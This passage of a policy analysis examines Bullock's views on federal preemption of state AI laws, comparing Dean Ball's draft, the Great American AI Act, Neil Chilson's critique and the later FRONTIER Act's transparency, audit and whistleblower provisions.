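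### A bill that displaces parts of SB 53

If Congress passed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety information and protecting their whistleblowers, Bullock would let it displace the transparency and whistleblower provisions of SB 53 (sections 2 and 4), along with similar laws in other states. Illinois could keep its audit requirement, because the bill wouldn't require audits. In July 2026 he called a broader exchange of federal requirements for preemption of state laws, covering audits, transparency and incident reporting, "a very reasonable compromise."

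If the same bill also displaced state laws on self-driving cars, a state that required a human safety driver would lose that rule, and nothing in a bill about frontier developers would replace it. Bullock wants to prevent this mismatch between the state laws a bill displaces and the federal rules it creates.

One-to-one preemption still doesn't guarantee that the federal rule is as strong as the state one. SB 53 protects employees who handle catastrophic risks when they disclose those risks. A federal law that protected only reports of lawbreaking would cover the same subject and leave those employees worse off. Bullock supports a stronger bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect disclosures to the government about "substantial and specific" dangers even where nobody has broken a law. But his four rules don't require the replacement to be that strong.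 The floor preemption that Trahan has called for would solve this problem by keeping stronger state laws, though companies would face more than one standard again.

### Dean Ball's proposal

Bullock thought the proposal that came closest to the right balance was one drafted by Dean Ball, a policy writer who served in the Trump administration. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past three years to publish a safety framework. Companies with at least 25 million monthly users, if minors may foreseeably use their products, would have to publish a description of how they intend their models to behave. So would developers of language models made for children. The FTC would enforce these duties.

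In exchange, states could not put new obligations on AI developers in four areas for three years:

- algorithmic pricing;
- algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring, housing or credit;
- disclosure mandates, including disclosure of safety assessments and of AI-generated content;
- mental health, including compulsive use and the risk of self-harm.

Bullock praised the draft for setting a time limit and for defining what it would preempt much better than other public proposals did. He declined to say whether the trade was good policy or politically viable.

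He also thought the mental health category was much too broad. He believed Ball meant to target state laws on AI therapy and suggested naming those laws more specifically, since the definition would otherwise catch many harmless or useful laws on local matters. But the ban applies only to obligations on how developers develop, train, evaluate or release models. In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that introduced the draft, Ball wrote that states could still regulate how mental health professionals use AI. Bullock therefore seems to have misjudged Ball's target, and the draft threatens local rules less than he suggested. Its breadth is still a problem, because for three years a state probably could not require a developer to train its chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal teenager. The federal part would only make large developers disclose what they do to protect minors.

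The draft also fits Bullock's rules less well than his praise suggests. It pairs its ban on state disclosure mandates with federal transparency duties, but it bans state rules on pricing and discrimination without adding federal ones. Those bans are deregulatory, so under Bullock's rules Congress should first decide that nobody ought to regulate these areas. Ball proposes a "learning period" instead. He cites Bullock's point that preemption works best where people agree on the right regulation, and he accepts that no such agreement exists for AI. He responds that AI is too new for novel statutes, and that people can still sue under ordinary tort law when it harms them.

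### Who decides what is narrow?

Bullock admits that "narrow" is relative, and his rules give no test for it. Congress would first decide how narrow preemption should be when it writes the clause, and courts would decide again when companies and states disagree about what the clause means. Careful readers can disagree completely about whether preemption is narrow. Bullock called GAAIA's preemption sweeping, while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the policy newsletter Out of Control, called it "extremely narrow."

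A test that matches state laws to federal ones is easier to apply. A legislator can compare a section of SB 53 with a federal bill to see whether both address the same problem. A list of named state laws would be even clearer, but states could pass new versions, so Congress would have to describe categories, and courts would have to interpret them. A good match also doesn't settle when Congress should preempt. The Carnegie Endowment study names transparency as a possible starting point for federal rules but adds that state experiments may be valuable in the near term.

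### Would two years be long enough?

Because AI changes so fast, Bullock suspected even Ball's three years might be too long. He suggested two years might be short enough for Congress and the states to keep learning from each other. Some opponents object to any such pause. MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* describes GAAIA's three-year term as a ban on state legislation.

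Two years is not much time for companies. A two-year ban on state audits could end soon after federal audits began, because Ball's draft would give developers 180 days just to publish their first documents, and CAISI would probably need longer to write audit rules and license auditors. Companies might also be unsure which state laws the ban covered if it exempted "generally applicable" ones, since Bullock finds little agreement among experts about what that phrase means.

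The harm from this uncertainty would depend on which laws Congress displaced. Under Ball's draft, the ban on state laws would expire but the federal transparency duties would be permanent, so if SB 53 came back into force, a developer already publishing a federal safety framework would have little new to do. The end of a ban on state discrimination rules could be more disruptive, because a company might have designed its products assuming that no state could regulate them.

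A time limit means that supporters of preemption must win another vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to end it. Bullock's historical examples do little to support the two-year figure, though. Congress set no expiry date for the preemption in the Airline Deregulation Act, and he relies on the speed of AI progress instead. The Internet Tax Freedom Act did have a sunset, as Alvarez notes, but Congress kept extending its ban on internet access taxes and made it permanent in 2016. Companies might expect Congress to do the same with AI preemption, which would give them more certainty than a two-year limit suggests and give states more reason to distrust the deadline.

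## How did Bullock judge the Great American AI Act, and was his reading right?

In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed federal rules for frontier AI in exchange for limits on state law, a version of the trade Bullock had been describing. Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities that Anthropic had announced in April, prompted her to join him. In July Bullock called their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt too much state law.

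### The bargain

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Critical safety incidents would have to be reported to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put people in imminent danger. Large developers would also have to hire CAISI-licensed auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Breaking the transparency rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the rules. CAISI's funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

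In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft exempted generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and laws about what happens once a model is in use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, this is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered AI systems and automated decisions as well as models.

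Bullock particularly liked that the draft let federal agencies write detailed rules. For instance, the Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks, and so demand more than the cursory one xAI publishes under SB 53.

But he thought the whistleblower section was seriously defective, because it protected only employees who report violations of federal law. State laws already protect those employees, including in California, where most of them live.

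The problem may be worse than Bullock suggests. Trahan's office listed whistleblower protection among the state standards that GAAIA would "federalize," and Roll Call reported that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. If courts decided that GAAIA displaced SB 53's whistleblower provisions, employees would lose protection they have now.

Bullock also found no clear way to make a company act on an audit. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. CAISI might try to solve this by regulation, but courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both the whistleblower and the audit provisions.

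A LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, describes another gap. GAAIA has no clause about what happens to the rest of the act if a court strikes down one part, and courts usually presume that the rest survives. Companies could challenge the transparency rules as compelled speech. If they won, those federal rules would be gone, but states would still be unable to enforce their own laws.

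### Which state laws would fall?

Bullock's main objection depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating." No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so he compares it with two phrases that courts already know. A statute that preempts state laws "relating to" a subject covers any that refer to the subject or have a connection with it. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, preempts a state law only if it "expressly regulates" the subject, so a court looks at whether the law's text names that subject. Bullock places the breadth of GAAIA's phrase somewhere between the two.

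He argues that courts might therefore consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court considered a federal law that stops states from regulating the operation of slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs whose treatment it considered inhumane. The Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and was preempted. The justices reasoned that a state could otherwise regulate slaughterhouses however it liked by banning the sale of their meat.

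A state could try the same thing with AI by banning the sale of chatbots that behave in a certain way. If companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models, Bullock expects a court to treat the ban as a rule about development. He concedes that the preemption language in the meat case was broader than GAAIA's. The case is good evidence that courts dislike evasion, but it doesn't show that they would read the word "specifically" broadly enough to cover an ordinary product law.

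On this reading, GAAIA would reach well beyond the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thought it would "almost certainly" preempt these measures:

- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data;
- Texas's TRAIGA, which bans building AI systems that pose as children in sexual conversations, or building them in order to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
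- Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for its AI Act;
- some California privacy regulations on automated decision-making.

He was unsure about the many state laws on chatbots and child safety, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but he thought operators might have to change a model's training to comply.

Bullock worried more about laws that states had not yet written. He saw SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as a foundation for later laws. As the risks became harder to deny, he expected states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and GAAIA would block the ones about AI development. He feared that it could lock in an inadequate framework "indefinitely," because states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does. But the ban had a three-year limit, so it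 seems unlikely to last indefinitely unless Congress kept renewing it, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes.

### Chilson's missing word

Neil Chilson, who writes the newsletter Out of Control, replied that Bullock had left out the word "model." Bullock repeatedly describes GAAIA as preempting laws on "AI development," but the clause covers the development of an AI *model*. The draft defines a model as a set of learned parameter values, or weights, whereas a chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model.

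Many state laws use "developer" for anyone who builds an AI system, but GAAIA would treat much of that work as deployment because it starts after another company has released the underlying model. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model," including offering and using products that incorporate one.

Bullock quoted the clause and the definition in full, so he didn't hide the word from his readers. But some of his examples hold only if you ignore that word.

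AB 2013 is not one of them. Trahan's office says GAAIA would preempt it, and Chilson accepts that its rules on documenting training data arguably regulate model development. AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, but GAAIA's sponsors wanted to spare startups and open-source developers, who would no longer have to disclose anything under either law. This is deregulatory preemption, though the sponsors chose it openly.

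Trahan's office also lists part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. GAAIA would replace that requirement with voluntary standards. Watermarking a product's output looks more like deployment than training, so Trahan, a sponsor of the draft, seems to have read the clause more broadly than Chilson did. A court would not have to follow her office's list, but the list makes it hard to accept Chilson's description of the clause as "extremely narrow."

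Texas's law is a harder case. Chilson points out that it regulates AI systems, and that the state's attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. He concludes that Texas cannot enforce the law against model development. That goes too far, because the state could wait until deployment and then penalize a company for what it intended when it built the system. If the company had trained its own model for that purpose, its choice of training objectives would be "development" under GAAIA. A court could plausibly block the law in that situation and still let Texas use it against someone who builds an abusive application on another company's model, so Bullock's "almost certainly" is too strong for the law as a whole.

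Chilson is most convincing about Idaho. Its law requires chatbot operators to make disclosures, follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts, protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. An operator can do all this with filters, instructions to the model, parental controls and human review, without retraining the model. The law also exempts a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. Bullock had said only that GAAIA "might (or might not)" preempt such laws, but Idaho's was a poor example even for that cautious claim. Chilson is probably right about Colorado too, since SB 189 mostly concerns how companies use automated decisions, though he accepts that a few of its duties might fall on model developers.

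A law that companies could satisfy only by retraining a model would be a closer call. Chilson doubts that it would "specifically" regulate model development, and he thinks very few such laws exist. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the question open.

The word "model" also narrows the clause less than Chilson suggests. The clause applies to *any* AI model, not just the frontier models he stresses, which only a few companies build, and its definition of development includes fine-tuning. GAAIA could therefore block a state rule about how a small firm trains a model to rank job applicants, even though none of the federal duties for frontier developers would apply to that firm. Bullock's one-to-one preemption would avoid this mismatch.

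His worry about future laws also holds up, because Chilson agrees that GAAIA would displace state safety rules for frontier models. If Illinois decided in 2028 to make developers fix the problems that auditors find, GAAIA would probably stop it, even though the federal audit rules might not require those fixes.

Bullock does not appear to have answered Chilson in print, but he proposed in his article to settle the argument by amending the clause if the sponsors believed it covered only laws like SB 53. He expected clear proof of that limit to lead most of the AI safety community, and perhaps child safety advocates, to support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

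### Critics who rejected the draft

Others opposed such a bargain. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

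Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group, began running advertisements in Trahan's home state against preemption days before the draft's release. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the "floor" of state AI law into a federal "ceiling." The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which is close to Bullock's position.

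ARI's more detailed argument is that GAAIA separates development from deployment more neatly than anyone can in practice. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that only developers can change training data and model weights, so many rules on discrimination, wages, child safety and artists' likenesses are rules about development. This is overstated for chatbots, because an operator can block a harmful answer without retraining the model. ARI has a better point about evidence. A worker who suspects that a hiring model discriminates may need training records that only the developer has, and a state law requiring developers to keep or share those records could well fall under the clause.

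Bullock agreed that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but he thought that critics who dismissed it were underestimating the downside of having no federal law. He asked which bill was adequate if GAAIA was not. He thought most of the alternatives in Congress were inoffensive proposals for voluntary processes, with a few exceptions such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

As evidence of the harm of inaction, Bullock cited the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12, eight days after the draft's release. The company got no due process, and Bullock expected more case-by-case decisions like this, increasingly made by national security agencies, unless Congress created a proper procedure.

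This is a strong argument for legislation, but a weaker one for GAAIA. The official summary of the draft described no procedure for suspending a dangerous model, and nothing that would have stopped the government from using export controls again. GAAIA would have given officials better information and more expertise, but they could still have improvised.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both versions, credited the improvement to advice from researchers and civil society (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This supports Bullock's advice to engage with the draft, though outright opposition may have helped too.

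The new bill would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate companies that deploy or use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI.

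Much of the dispute between Bullock and Chilson would disappear under this text. AB 2013 would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk, and so would TRAIGA's prohibitions, because they are not disclosure, audit or reporting rules. The exemption for protecting minors should cover Idaho's law.

The bill also deals with the problem that Fable 5 exposed. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," but would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, although an administration might still claim other grounds.

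These orders also give audits more force. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. For other problems, the developer would have to describe in writing how it is responding to the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would then give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough.

ARI welcomed some of the changes but listed several remaining problems in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*:

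- **No sunset.** GAAIA's preemption would have ended after three years. The new bill's preemption has no end date.
- **A gap at the start.** Preemption would begin immediately, but ARI expects the market for licensed auditors to take years to develop. The bill would also give large developers at least a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks, so for a time neither SB 53 nor the federal rule might require one.
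- **Loose drafting.** ARI fears that the clause could catch laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill's text gives some reason for this, because one part of the incident-reporting category covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones.
- **No whistleblower channel.** The bill drops GAAIA's whistleblower section altogether.

The last change may do less harm than it seems to, because the three preempted areas concern disclosures, audits and reports by or about developers, not retaliation against employees. SB 53's whistleblower protections would therefore probably remain in force. GAAIA put those protections at greater risk and offered a weak federal substitute.

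Bullock does not appear to have commented publicly on the FRONTIER Act. LawAI's selection of his recent publications, which runs to October, includes nothing about the bill, though it does include recommended amendments to California's incident-reporting rules, which the bill would displace.

Judging by his four rules, he would probably consider this preemption clause much better than GAAIA's, since it covers narrow, recognizable categories and mostly pairs each with a federal rule. He would probably want to tighten the incident-reporting language and delay preemption until the federal duties begin. The lack of a sunset conflicts most clearly with his rules, because he thought even three years might be too long. The bill leaves little other room for revision. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the bill covers, but could not lower them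 if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that as the latest action in September. By November Trahan was calling for floor preemption instead. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
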